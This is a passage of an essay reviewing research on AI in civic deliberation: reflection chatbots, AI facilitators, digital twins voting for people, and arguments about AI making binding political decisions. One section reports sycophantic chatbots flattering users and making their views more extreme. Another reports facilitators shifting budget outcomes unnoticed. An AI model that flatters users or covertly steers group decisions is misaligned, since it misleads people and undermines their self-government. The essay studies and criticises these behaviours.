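Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' views. The second effect grew to about 6 points in conversations long enough for four rounds of suggestions. Views on gun laws changed no more than in unassisted conversations. The researchers found no lasting effect when they followed up with participants nearly three months later.

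Restating someone's point normally shows that you listened, but this tool let people send a restatement without having listened. Some partners probably felt understood because of a sentence that a model wrote. However, the people who used the tool also became more willing to respect their opponents, so the benefit wasn't only that partners felt understood.

Other tools ask questions and let people answer in their own words. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which a chatbot prompted people to set out the arguments for their position. People with extreme positions became more moderate and gave more money across party lines than those who had only received help with grammar. They had considered other perspectives more, though their arguments were no better. The effects persisted only partly after a month. Participants felt as much in control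 as the comparison groups did. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the people whose positions changed most included those with little initial confidence and those who readily follow political leaders.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot improves a later one between people. They used the first step of the AI Reflectors that Revel and Pénigaud proposed, and Revel helped lead the study. Before joining a three-person text discussion, 1,173 Americans each spent seven minutes talking to a neutral chatbot, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason.

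A model then scored the 391 discussions for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median group that had watched the video. The gain was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with more extreme positions than the video did. People changed their opinions by about the same total amount in all three conditions, but those who used the chatbot did so earlier.

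This is a promising use of AI because the chatbot's role ends before the discussion begins. One weakness is that the same model served as chatbot and judge. People may have picked up its way of arguing and then received higher scores for it. A check against a second model and human ratings of 108 messages make this less worrying, but a larger human check would help.

### AI facilitators in live discussions

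In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put AI into the discussion itself. Groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member knew facts that the others didn't, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool their facts to find the best one.

When a new message arrived, a model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that message. It was not given the correct answer. The best candidate was chosen by 15 of 46 groups without an AI facilitator and 26 of 46 with one, whether the messages went to the whole group or privately to each member.

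Some of this gain may come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members picked the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to choose the same candidate, whether or not it was the best one. But groups with a shared facilitator also pooled more knowledge, revealing an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7. The facilitator did not even out how much each person wrote, as the differences were about the same with and without it.

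The town's decision is more like dividing a budget among people who want different things than choosing the best candidate. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed for up to five minutes how to split donations between charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred it, mainly because it seemed more inclusive. The transcripts showed no improvement in how equally people took part, a mismatch that Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion".

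### The Waves trial in Camden

Neighbours have more reason to get to know each other than strangers in a short experiment do. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes an online deliberation about adult social care among residents of Camden, in London. Demos runs the €1 million Waves trial with several partners, including two English councils. More than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Then 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect Camden's population, met online for three sessions.

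A trained facilitator led part of the discussion. Participants ran other parts themselves, with software prompting people who hadn't spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. The organisers kept mixing the groups, and people carried ideas from one to the next. Between 83% and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run sessions.

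People who are given the opportunity to speak may still stay quiet, though. One participant said that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several people found the self-run discussions too long at 10 to 15 minutes, a complaint Demos says is rare with a trained facilitator. A facilitator can hear that someone is nervous and make it easier for her to speak, whereas a prompt may only remind her that she has been silent.

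Participants did form relationships. Part of the discussion was audio only, which the organisers thought might make people more comfortable speaking. It didn't seem to make much difference, and several participants would have preferred to see each other. Starting with cameras on helped, because people could picture each other once the video was off. These are an organiser's impressions of one small group, but they fit the experience at Stanford, where Gelauff and colleagues have not managed to reproduce online the friendships that form over coffee and shared meals.

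### Why it matters who does the talking

Suppose an hour alone with a chatbot led each resident to the same view she would have reached after a weekend of discussion with her neighbours. The council would get the same advice for less money. Would the town lose anything?

Someone who values deliberation for its own sake would say that residents lose something when they talk to a chatbot instead of each other. If a tenant tells a bar owner that she can't sleep, he has to answer her and may have to face her again. A chatbot can describe her problem accurately, but he doesn't owe it an answer. People also learn to chair a meeting, lose an argument or make a concession by doing these things with others. A group that settles on weekend closure after arguing about it can explain why it rejected the alternatives, and it has made a proposal together, which residents who reached the same view separately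 have not.

Enríquez and colleagues similarly argue that the benefits of deliberation come from people's own engagement. If a machine produced agreement without that engagement, people would miss out on the learning that makes agreement valuable and helps them feel bound by it. Experiments could test the part of this argument that concerns effects. But finding that a chatbot taught people just as much would not refute the claim that citizens should govern themselves.

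The best reply is that most people never get that weekend with their neighbours. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes what Fishkin called a trilemma between equality, mass participation and deliberation. An election can include everyone equally without much deliberation, while a mini-public can offer equality and deliberation to only a few people. France's Great National Debate of 2019 drew 1.9 million online contributions, but its 21 assemblies of randomly selected citizens came closer to deliberation, according to Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*.

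Automatic facilitation could bring more people into small groups. In December 2022, the Stanford platform hosted 7,863 people from 32 countries, speaking 19 languages, for discussions about bullying in virtual worlds. Without it, human moderators would have had to cover 1,736 hours of meetings. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether this kind of process could also make people more deliberative voters.

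The reply holds when AI helps people talk who otherwise wouldn't have, but not if the council cancels its citizens' assembly because a chatbot has already interviewed everyone. It is also a stronger argument for the Stanford platform, which adds conversations between people, than for a private chatbot, which adds reflection. Both are worth having, but only the platform adds directly to deliberation.

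### Who chooses the question?

Participants on the Stanford platform decide when to leave a topic, but the organiser normally chooses the topics, their order and the arguments on display. If the agenda for the main street lists "air quality", "trade" and "deliveries", a group could talk for two hours without discussing the resident who can't walk from the car park. This could happen without anyone silencing her, because her problem has no obvious place on the agenda.

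Human organisers have always had this power. AI makes it easier to use without much thought, because a model can draft an agenda in seconds and the same agenda can go to hundreds of groups. Gelauff and colleagues want human experts to check such drafts. Participants should have a say too. The platform already lets groups write, edit and rank questions for a panel of experts at the end of a discussion. A council could use the same procedure at the start to let each group add or reject a topic.

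### Steering through prompts

A facilitator can also influence a decision through what it says and when, even if nobody intends to persuade the participants. In the charity experiment, AI facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, although overall agreement did not change. In a town budget of £100,000, a 5.5-point shift would move £5,500. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators had this influence, so they probably did not notice it.

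Some useful help also steers the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments in which a bot widened the range of arguments in a chat by finding missing ones and adding them. But identifying missing arguments requires a judgment about which arguments belong in the discussion, and here the bot's judgment replaces the group's. In Braley, Pei and colleagues' *Beyond Moderation* (2025), the AI facilitator goes further and supplies part of the content by writing consensus statements for participants to vote on during the discussion, much as the Habermas Machine does.

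The Stanford designers limit this risk by having people vet the arguments in advance. Their software also skips some prompts at random so they can measure how well the prompts work. A council could use the same method to look for steering. If groups that received a prompt about lost trade ended up much more opposed to closure than groups that didn't, the council should publish the difference alongside the result. The council would need many groups to detect a small effect, so it couldn't check a single meeting of twelve this way.

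### Flattery

Language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. A resident who tells a chatbot that the closure is a plot against shopkeepers may get a sympathetic summary of her reasons and become more certain that she is right. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. Participants saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although both were equally slanted. User satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for choosing a chatbot for civic discussion.

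CivicChats is an attempt to build a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote on American ballot measures without flattering them. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes its three modes. One answers factual questions, one gives strong arguments against the user's position, and one asks what values lie behind that position and what would change the user's mind. The researchers also built CivicEval, which scores conversations on whether the chatbot was even-handed and challenged the user appropriately.

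The reflective mode seems best suited to a resident preparing for a meeting. A chatbot that always argues the other side can push people away from a sound view as easily as from a bad one, though it helps that users choose this mode knowingly. CivicEval measures how the chatbot behaves, so a high score wouldn't show that voters reason better. The researchers have begun a study comparing the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot, which should be a better test of that.

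### Will people come if an AI runs the meeting?

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation. The experiment randomly varied whether a human or an AI performed each task. When AI did the work, people were modestly less willing to take part, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected the deliberation to be worse. They were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which researchers often consider its most promising uses, but had no clear objection to AI fact-checking.

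Reluctance varied with people's views of AI. Those who saw large benefits and few risks in it showed little or no reluctance, so using AI could drive away one part of the public more than another. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide".

In later experiments, people who had taken part reacted more favourably. Participants in the charity study preferred AI facilitation to none, especially if they cared more about the outcome. The bot that added missing arguments worked about as well when people knew it was AI. These findings don't contradict the German survey, because the experiments included only people who had already joined an online study and so couldn't show who would have refused an invitation. People who prefer an AI facilitator to none may also still prefer a human.

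The German respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and attitudes may have changed since. A council could test how residents respond in practice by randomly inviting some to a meeting with a human facilitator and others to a meeting with an AI facilitator, then comparing who accepts. If residents who distrust AI stay away from the AI-facilitated meetings, the participants could represent the town less well, even if cheaper meetings bring in more people.

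## May an AI agent deliberate or vote for someone?

A carer who can't leave home on the evening of the street meeting could send an AI agent in her place. The agent would interview her beforehand, then argue at the meeting for early deliveries and a bench outside the pharmacy. An agent that deliberates or votes for a particular person is an AI representative, which some researchers call a digital twin. Unlike a simulated resident, which stands for a whole social group, it acts for a real person who can object to what it does.

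### From voting avatars to working systems

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen could train a software agent to vote on separate proposals. Elections offer voters bundles of policies, so someone who likes one party's transport plans and another's housing plans has to give up one of them. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) describes a fictional voter, Sylvia, whose "voting avatar" brings her the political agenda each morning and proposes a vote. One day it warns her that her vote clashes with positions she took two months earlier, and she ignores the warning.

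Language models made the idea testable. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested it in a 2024 study that is now the first chapter of Gudiño's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. They used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. They trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals.

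Today's models would probably score higher, but the test is weaker evidence about representation than the term "digital twin" suggests. The models hadn't seen any choices made by the people they were predicting, so they were guessing what similar people would want. They were also less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education. They seemed more useful for estimating the whole group's preferences from a small sample, which is closer to polling than to representation.

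The thesis then builds digital twins of Swiss political parties from lawmakers' records between 2003 and 2023. When these agents deliberated, their statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties. But because each twin represents a whole party, no single member can say that it misrepresented her.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents already deliberate for people. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. At intervals she chooses, it joins open discussions if it judges that its memory covers them well enough. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the statements that agents have proposed and may add one of its own. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, then picks the winning statement. She can edit or withdraw her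 agent's contributions later, but she may not know that it is making them.

AI agents could also vote in company elections on behalf of shareholders. People who own shares through a mutual fund usually leave the voting to its managers. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% opted in. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose agents that would learn each investor's views and vote accordingly, but have not yet tried this with real investors.

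### How accurately can an agent predict a person's answers?

The usual way to build an agent is to give a language model the transcript of a long interview with a person. The model then reads the transcript and answers new questions as that person would. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) did this for 1,052 Americans. To test the agents, the researchers compared the agents' survey answers with the participants' own. They also had the participants answer again two weeks later, since people don't always give the same answers twice.

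normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matches ÷ share the person repeats

If a tenant repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 68% of them, the agent scores 85%, which was the study's result on a general social survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that people can easily misread this score as a rate of agreement, which would be lower. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes later figures from the same project: 83% for agents with an interview and 74% for agents with only demographic details. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 66%.

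Another project, Twin-2K-500, built twins from more than 500 survey answers per person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a larger study in which the correlation between such twins' answers and their humans' was only 0.20. Twins with the full set of answers were 74.8% accurate, and twins with only demographic details were 74.6% accurate.

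High accuracy and a weak correlation can occur together because people often give the same answer. If 75 of 100 residents favour early deliveries, an agent that answers yes for everyone is right 75% of the time without distinguishing one resident from another. Its 25 mistakes all affect residents in the minority, who most need a representative.

The weakest results concern choices between conflicting values. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had 46 adults complete an hour-long written interview with an AI and then answer 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Simply predicting the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time. A second model checked the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, and in 85% of cases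 it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The same interviews did help predict personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't delegate value-laden decisions to such agents.

The study was small, and its interviews covered people's lives in general. An agent that had asked the carer about the street itself would have more relevant information. But before letting it speak for her, the town should check that it predicts decisions of this kind better than the majority's answer does.

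### Who gains influence when agents deliberate?

Even an agent that predicts its user perfectly may argue her case badly. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents debate on behalf of individuals. In the first test, agents representing invented people held 1,000 discussions to write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. They always agreed at the earliest possible point. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time. But they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group where they had no agent, so they would often have got that rule without being represented.

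The researchers then made disagreement harder to avoid by having five agents divide a budget between four priorities. On privacy, for example, these included limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data. Each agent sent one message per round, and a separate model kept redrafting the budget. The researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to what the person wanted:

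similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p₁ is the percentage the person wanted for the first priority and g₁ is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got 25 for each would score 100 − ½ × (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) = 80.

Across 5,947 of these discussions, people gained influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their wishes in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than giving them honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. It made no difference whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories. Among the underlying models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

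In a second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when they had an agent in the group than when they didn't. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 if the effect is steady. Going from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3.1, and speaking last instead of first added 1.75. If the effects of longer messages and less cooperation add up, a resident who knew about both could gain as much from them as from having an agent at all.

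Talkative and stubborn people also do well in ordinary meetings, but anyone can copy an agent's winning instructions, and a campaign group could send them to all its supporters. An organiser can limit message length and change the speaking order each round, but would find it harder to limit stubbornness. People could also mislead their own agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study how group members might strategically choose which preferences to reveal to their agents.

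### Being represented compared with taking part

Anthis and colleagues next recruited 746 Americans, who each went through three ways of setting a budget, in random order.

| Process | What the person did | Who or what else took part | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued for their own view | Four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | Gave an interview | Their agent, among other AI agents | 6.9 |
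| Single AI | Gave an interview | One model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

"Direct" discussion therefore meant one person talking with AI agents, and nobody talked to another human in any of the three processes. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the agents, which may have lowered the score for direct discussion.

Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% corresponds to a questionnaire completed after each process. Representation closed just over half of the satisfaction gap on the ten-point scale in the table (0.8 of 1.5 points), and about 40% on ratings given during the processes. Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between representation and direct discussion.

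Better predictions might not close the rest of the gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in these judgements explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. Some missed being in control, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative liked representation more, so a company trying to please its users would have a reason to build stubborn agents. 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system.

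When asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, which the study didn't include, participants split evenly. The experiment gives good evidence that people would rather have an agent in a debate than submit their views to a single AI that decides alone, but a council can't use it to judge how having an agent compares with attending a real meeting.

### The case for sending an agent

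For most public decisions, the alternative to an AI agent is no public input. A council may settle dozens of small matters in a month, and few residents will read the papers for any of them. A councillor who represents 3,000 people has probably never spent an hour asking any one of them what they want. Lazar and Manuali, who are sceptical of AI representatives, accept that political representation already has a principal-agent problem, meaning that the person acting for you may not do what you want.

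The most ambitious proposal is Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025), in which every citizen would have an agent that voted on every bill. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in themselves. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who brings expertise and reads what the client has no time to read. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could join discussions that depend on confidential information, which companies and governments can't share with the public.

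Lavi recognises that such agents would hold sensitive information, but suggests that people now care less about political privacy and would need it less if power were widely shared. This is too optimistic, because an employer could still punish a shop worker for her views, and an agent's memory would reveal much more about those views than a ballot does.

People also delegate to one another. In proxy voting, someone who can't attend a union meeting might give her vote to a colleague with similar views. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) explains that this can make a group more accurate because people with central opinions attract followers and gain weight, while outliers lose it. That is useful for estimating a fact, such as the number of vans on the main street, but less useful for meeting the needs of a minority, such as three residents who need to park outside the pharmacy.

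Liquid democracy extends the idea by letting each person vote directly or pass her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on again. She can also take it back. A tenant might give her vote about the street to a neighbour who plans roads for a living, and he might pass both their votes to a colleague. Enríquez and colleagues reject this approach because they would rather use AI to help citizens deliberate for themselves than to restructure representation.

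Personal AI agents would prevent votes from accumulating with one popular delegate, but many agents may share the tendencies of the models they run on. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (textual similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, so the comparison is rough. Mixing models may not help much, since opinions were just as similar among agents hosted elsewhere, which probably used a wider range of models.

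A human proxy can also respond to what happens at the meeting. If he learns that the path from the supermarket car park is too steep, he can ring the carer, ask whether this changes her mind, and later explain his vote to her. He may see her the next day, and the result affects him too.

### A correct prediction is not a vote

An agent works from what its user has already said. Suppose the carer told it in March that she wanted to keep the cars, and in May a tenant describes how the traffic noise affects her children. If the agent never changes its position, it isn't deliberating. If it accepts a compromise, it has made a concession that the carer may never have considered. Her agent could ask her first, but then she would have to follow the discussion, which she had no time to do.

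A person represented by an agent may still learn something from the deliberation. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. Some of this change would probably happen whenever people divide a budget twice. Participants also rated the discussion while it was going on, whereas a Habermolt user is usually away. Low and colleagues acknowledge that on their platform the agents do most of the work that is meant to change people's minds.

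Lazar and Manuali also doubt that citizens can develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. They add that political argument between people brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, the carer may know that ambulances use the main street at night but not think to mention it until someone proposes bollards, and her agent can't raise the point if she never told it.

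Even if an agent could predict a person's vote without error, she would still need to cast it herself, because voting is an act and she can change her mind until she does it. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts that a customer would accept a loan still needs the customer's signature, because signing creates the obligation. Revel and Pénigaud add that voters decide for themselves how their preferences count, whereas an AI system infers this from their words in ways they can't follow. They doubt that people can give informed consent to a process they don't understand.

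The way a system turns predictions into votes can also decide the result. Fulay and colleagues give a formula for the share of a mutual fund's investors who support a proposal:

expected support = v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

For each investor, v is their share of the votes and π is the predicted probability that they would say yes. The proposal allows either using the probabilities as they are or first rounding each one to a yes or a no. Suppose a town has 100 residents with one vote each, and the model gives every one of them a 60% chance of supporting closure. Closure wins by 60 to 40 without rounding and by 100 to 0 with it, so the council would be told that the town was unanimous if the probabilities were rounded. If closure needed a two-thirds majority, it would pass only with rounding.

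A defender of delegation can reply that the carer authorised the agent when she set it up. People can be bound by what a lawyer or proxy does for them, even if they don't see each step. This answers much of the objection, but only for agents that people have chosen. It doesn't justify a council building agents from residents' old comments and counting their predicted votes, however accurate the predictions are. Authorisation also has limits, since someone who asked an agent to comment on bin collections hasn't authorised it to vote on closing her street.

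Fulay and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually go further and vote as the person would if she had more time and knowledge. People hope for something similar from a good trustee, who uses her own judgement on their behalf. But the two-week retest can't check such a prediction, because the better-informed person doesn't exist. If the carer objected to the vote, the system's operator could always answer that she would agree if she knew more. Fulay and colleagues also propose showing the person the reasoned result for her to consider, which seems much better because she is free to reject it.

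### When is delegation easier to defend?

The safest use of agents is advisory. The town could let residents' agents comment on minor planning matters that currently attract no comments, and label the results as the work of agents. If 40 agents objected to a new bus shelter, an officer could ask some of their owners why. If the agents were mistaken, the officer would only have made a few phone calls, and the council would still have learned about a possible problem. The stakes should be low and the decision easy to reverse, because the evidence on agents' accuracy is weakest where values conflict.

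The person should also be able to withdraw the agent and everything it has said for her. Habermolt only partly allows this. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future contributions, but users have to find and correct the old ones themselves. The more an agent does for its user, the more she has to correct if it has misunderstood her.

A right to make corrections isn't enough if people rarely use it. Of 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted opinions, only 8 revised one. Perhaps the others were satisfied, but many may never have looked. A council therefore shouldn't treat silence as approval. It could count an opinion as a resident's own only once she has confirmed it, and report unconfirmed opinions separately or leave them out.

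Ratification takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. A resident could reduce the burden by giving her agent standing permission on subjects such as bins and benches, while requiring it to ask her about anything that affects her home or her father's care. She should also see the arguments against her position before she approves the agent's statement, or she will only be confirming what she thought in March. All agents should have the same length limits and default settings, published by the council, so that influence doesn't depend on clever instructions.

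Shareholder voting meets some of these conditions. Most investors have little say now, and they could opt in and receive notice of each vote with the agent's reasons. A fund could begin by publishing the agents' predicted result beside its managers' actual vote, then ask a sample of investors which one they preferred. But votes in a fund depend on how much money people have invested, so even a successful trial wouldn't show that agents can treat citizens as equals.

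These conditions don't answer every objection. The carer's opinion may reach the council, but she still won't have met the tenant or found allies among the other carers. The town might also stop trying to make its meetings easier to attend. If it offers her an agent instead of paying someone to sit with her father for the evening, she loses the chance to attend in person, which she might have preferred.

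Letting an agent cast a binding vote also saves the voter little work, because most of the work is in reading the proposals and deciding what to think about them. An agent can help with that by summarising the plans or pointing out a conflict with the voter's earlier views, as Sylvia's avatar did. Marking the ballot takes a minute. Those minutes would add up over the hundreds of votes a year under Lavi's proposal, but in a town that votes once on its main street, the carer can mark her own ballot.

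## Why should the final judgement stay with people?

A ballot paper records very little. The carer's vote shows that she wants to keep the cars, but not that her father depends on the pharmacy, or that she would accept closure if the council put a parking bay outside it. A system that had interviewed every resident could use these details to look for a plan that suited more people than either option on the ballot. The vote also cannot be said to reveal the town's true will, because the result depends on the question and the counting rule. Revel and Pénigaud therefore take seriously the suggestion that a sophisticated AI process should replace voting.

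Isaac Asimov imagined a similar system in his 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. The town's system would be fairer because everyone would get an interview.

The idea also has supporters outside fiction. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. Some supporters may have been expressing frustration with politicians more than confidence in machines.

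### The case for letting a system decide

Sætra, who later criticised the Habermas Machine for losing the friction of real argument, has also written a careful defence of government by AI. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues from three premises:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
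2. Governments should carry out the policies that do best by those values.
3. In some complex areas, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies.

It follows that AI should have the power to choose and enact policy in those areas. This would be a technocracy, or rule by technical experts, with software as the expert. Citizens would still set society's goals. The third premise is hypothetical, and Sætra accepts that the argument fails if that premise never comes true.

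To set technical doubts aside, Sætra imagines that a society discovers a "magical decision box" and asks whether the society should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it clearly outperforms human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

Sætra thinks the usual objections are weaker than they look. Few people take an active part in politics now, and officials already make many of the detailed decisions, so handing those decisions to AI would change less than it seems. Everyone would be equally free to debate society's direction, which is easier to follow than the details of policy. People could also help design the software. In the WeBuildAI project, participatory design made a food donation service more efficient, and people saw its results as fairer. Sætra's defence depends on a reliable means of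 control, a backup, and human authority over the goals.

Instrumentalists value democracy because it tends to produce good results, so they have particular reason to accept a machine that governs better. Lechterman tests their view with an imaginary "algocrat", a system that has read everything people have ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Lechterman argues that if such a system reliably produced better results, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand over power.

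Other philosophers value democracy for the equal standing it gives citizens. Lechterman doubts that this rules out the algocrat, which is not a person and would not live among citizens as a privileged superior. A third view, which may be more convincing, is that people who had no hand in making their laws can't see their society as their own work, however well the laws serve them. Lechterman takes this concern seriously but leaves open how much injustice people should tolerate to keep their part in making the laws.

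### Can people check how the result came about?

Revel and Pénigaud oppose binding decisions by AI for several reasons. One is their doubt about informed consent, which also applies to AI representatives:

1. A decision can bind people legitimately only if they understand the rules for making it well enough to consent to them.
2. Residents can understand a count of votes, but not how a language model weighs thousands of interviews.

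The model's result should not bind people. Revel and Pénigaud add that each person must be able to see that the rules are clear to everyone else. In a show of hands, for example, even someone on the losing side knows that everyone in the hall saw the same hands.

The best objection to this argument is that people already live under rules they can't explain. Few voters could carry out the Schulze method, for example. But the shopkeeper can ask an expert she trusts to recount the ballots. So the argument should rest on a weaker premise, that people must be able to have a result checked, even if they can't check it themselves. A language model's verdict may fail even this test, because a second run can give a different answer.

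Lazar and Manuali set a broader standard, that procedures for settling conflicts between people's interests and values should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. They think a majority vote meets this standard if a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities, and they doubt that language models ever will. Simplicity also makes a procedure more secure. To rig a paper count, a cheat has to get past rival observers at many tables, whereas one hidden instruction to a model could change the result for the whole town.

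*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of what government owes the public. This seems right, since nobody can observe a councillor's thinking either. But a councillor gives reasons in public, and opponents can test them against what she said last year.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a just society must treat people as equals and also let them see that it does so, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and misjudge one another's interests. This principle of publicity requires officials who apply the law to give reasons that connect it to the facts of the case, and to make those reasons available to the person affected. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin does wrong even if the defendant is guilty. Police would do a similar wrong if they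 fined a motorist because drivers of her model of car tend to speed.

Machine learning often relies on such statistical similarities, and its users may be unable to explain the result. But publicity doesn't require a reason for every step. A police officer usually can't explain how she recognises a face, so a roadside camera that identifies a driver is no harder to justify on that score. A council could even use an opaque tool for routine cases if it publicly justified its choice of tool and had people decide the appeals.

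That concession allows a good deal of automation in administration, but it depends on an elected body having set the tool's aims, so it can't justify replacing that body.

### Who controls the system, and who answers for it?

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that citizens of a democratic state should share equally in controlling it. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model can't guarantee this, because residents can't verify that it gave their words equal weight. If both claims are right, a binding verdict from the model would deprive residents of equal control even if it had treated them equally.

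A defender of the system can answer that residents may keep control without making each decision. They don't vote on most council decisions, but they can vote out the councillors, and they could likewise vote each year on whether to keep the system. This would give them real power, though less than it appears to, because someone would write the system's instructions and choose its updates between votes. Even if Lechterman's algocrat is nobody's social superior, the people who maintain it could be. A town with one decision system might also lack the opposition that councillors face from rivals, who look for their mistakes and offer an alternative.

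Accountability raises a separate problem:

1. Whoever uses power over other people must answer for it, by defending the decision and bearing some consequence if the defence fails.
2. A language model can produce a defence, but it has no moral responsibility and nothing to lose.

Nobody answers for a verdict that a model reaches alone. Revel and Pénigaud draw on Pettit's work with Christian List about groups such as companies, churches and unions. These groups can answer for themselves because they maintain a coherent position, so others know what to expect from them. Revel and Pénigaud say language models can't do this, because they generate plausible justifications for almost anything. That may change, since a system that recorded its commitments and applied them consistently could be more predictable than many councils. But a councillor can lose her seat and her reputation, and it is hard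 to see what the equivalent would be for a model.

Sætra observes that when AI takes part in moral decisions today, we hold someone other than the computer responsible. The council could answer for its system as it answers for its contractors, but to answer for a particular decision, councillors must make the final judgement themselves. Suppose the street closes and a bar owner loses his business. If councillors can tell him only that the system has a good record, they are answering for buying the system, not for closing the street. They can answer for the closure if they can explain why they thought it was worth the risk to his bar, and would have rejected it if they had thought otherwise.

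### Should people defer to a better judge?

Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. An old objection to it is that people with more education, who would gain power, come disproportionately from privileged groups and share their biases. An AI belongs to no social class, so it might avoid this problem, at least if its training data didn't reproduce the same biases. Revel and Pénigaud, who cite the political philosophers Cristina Lafont and David Estlund, have a different worry:

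1. Among equals, authority is conditional, which means that people grant it and can withdraw it.
2. To withdraw it for good reason, people must be able to judge that the authority has gone wrong.
3. People who believe that a system's judgement is superior to their own on every question can't confidently judge that it has gone wrong.

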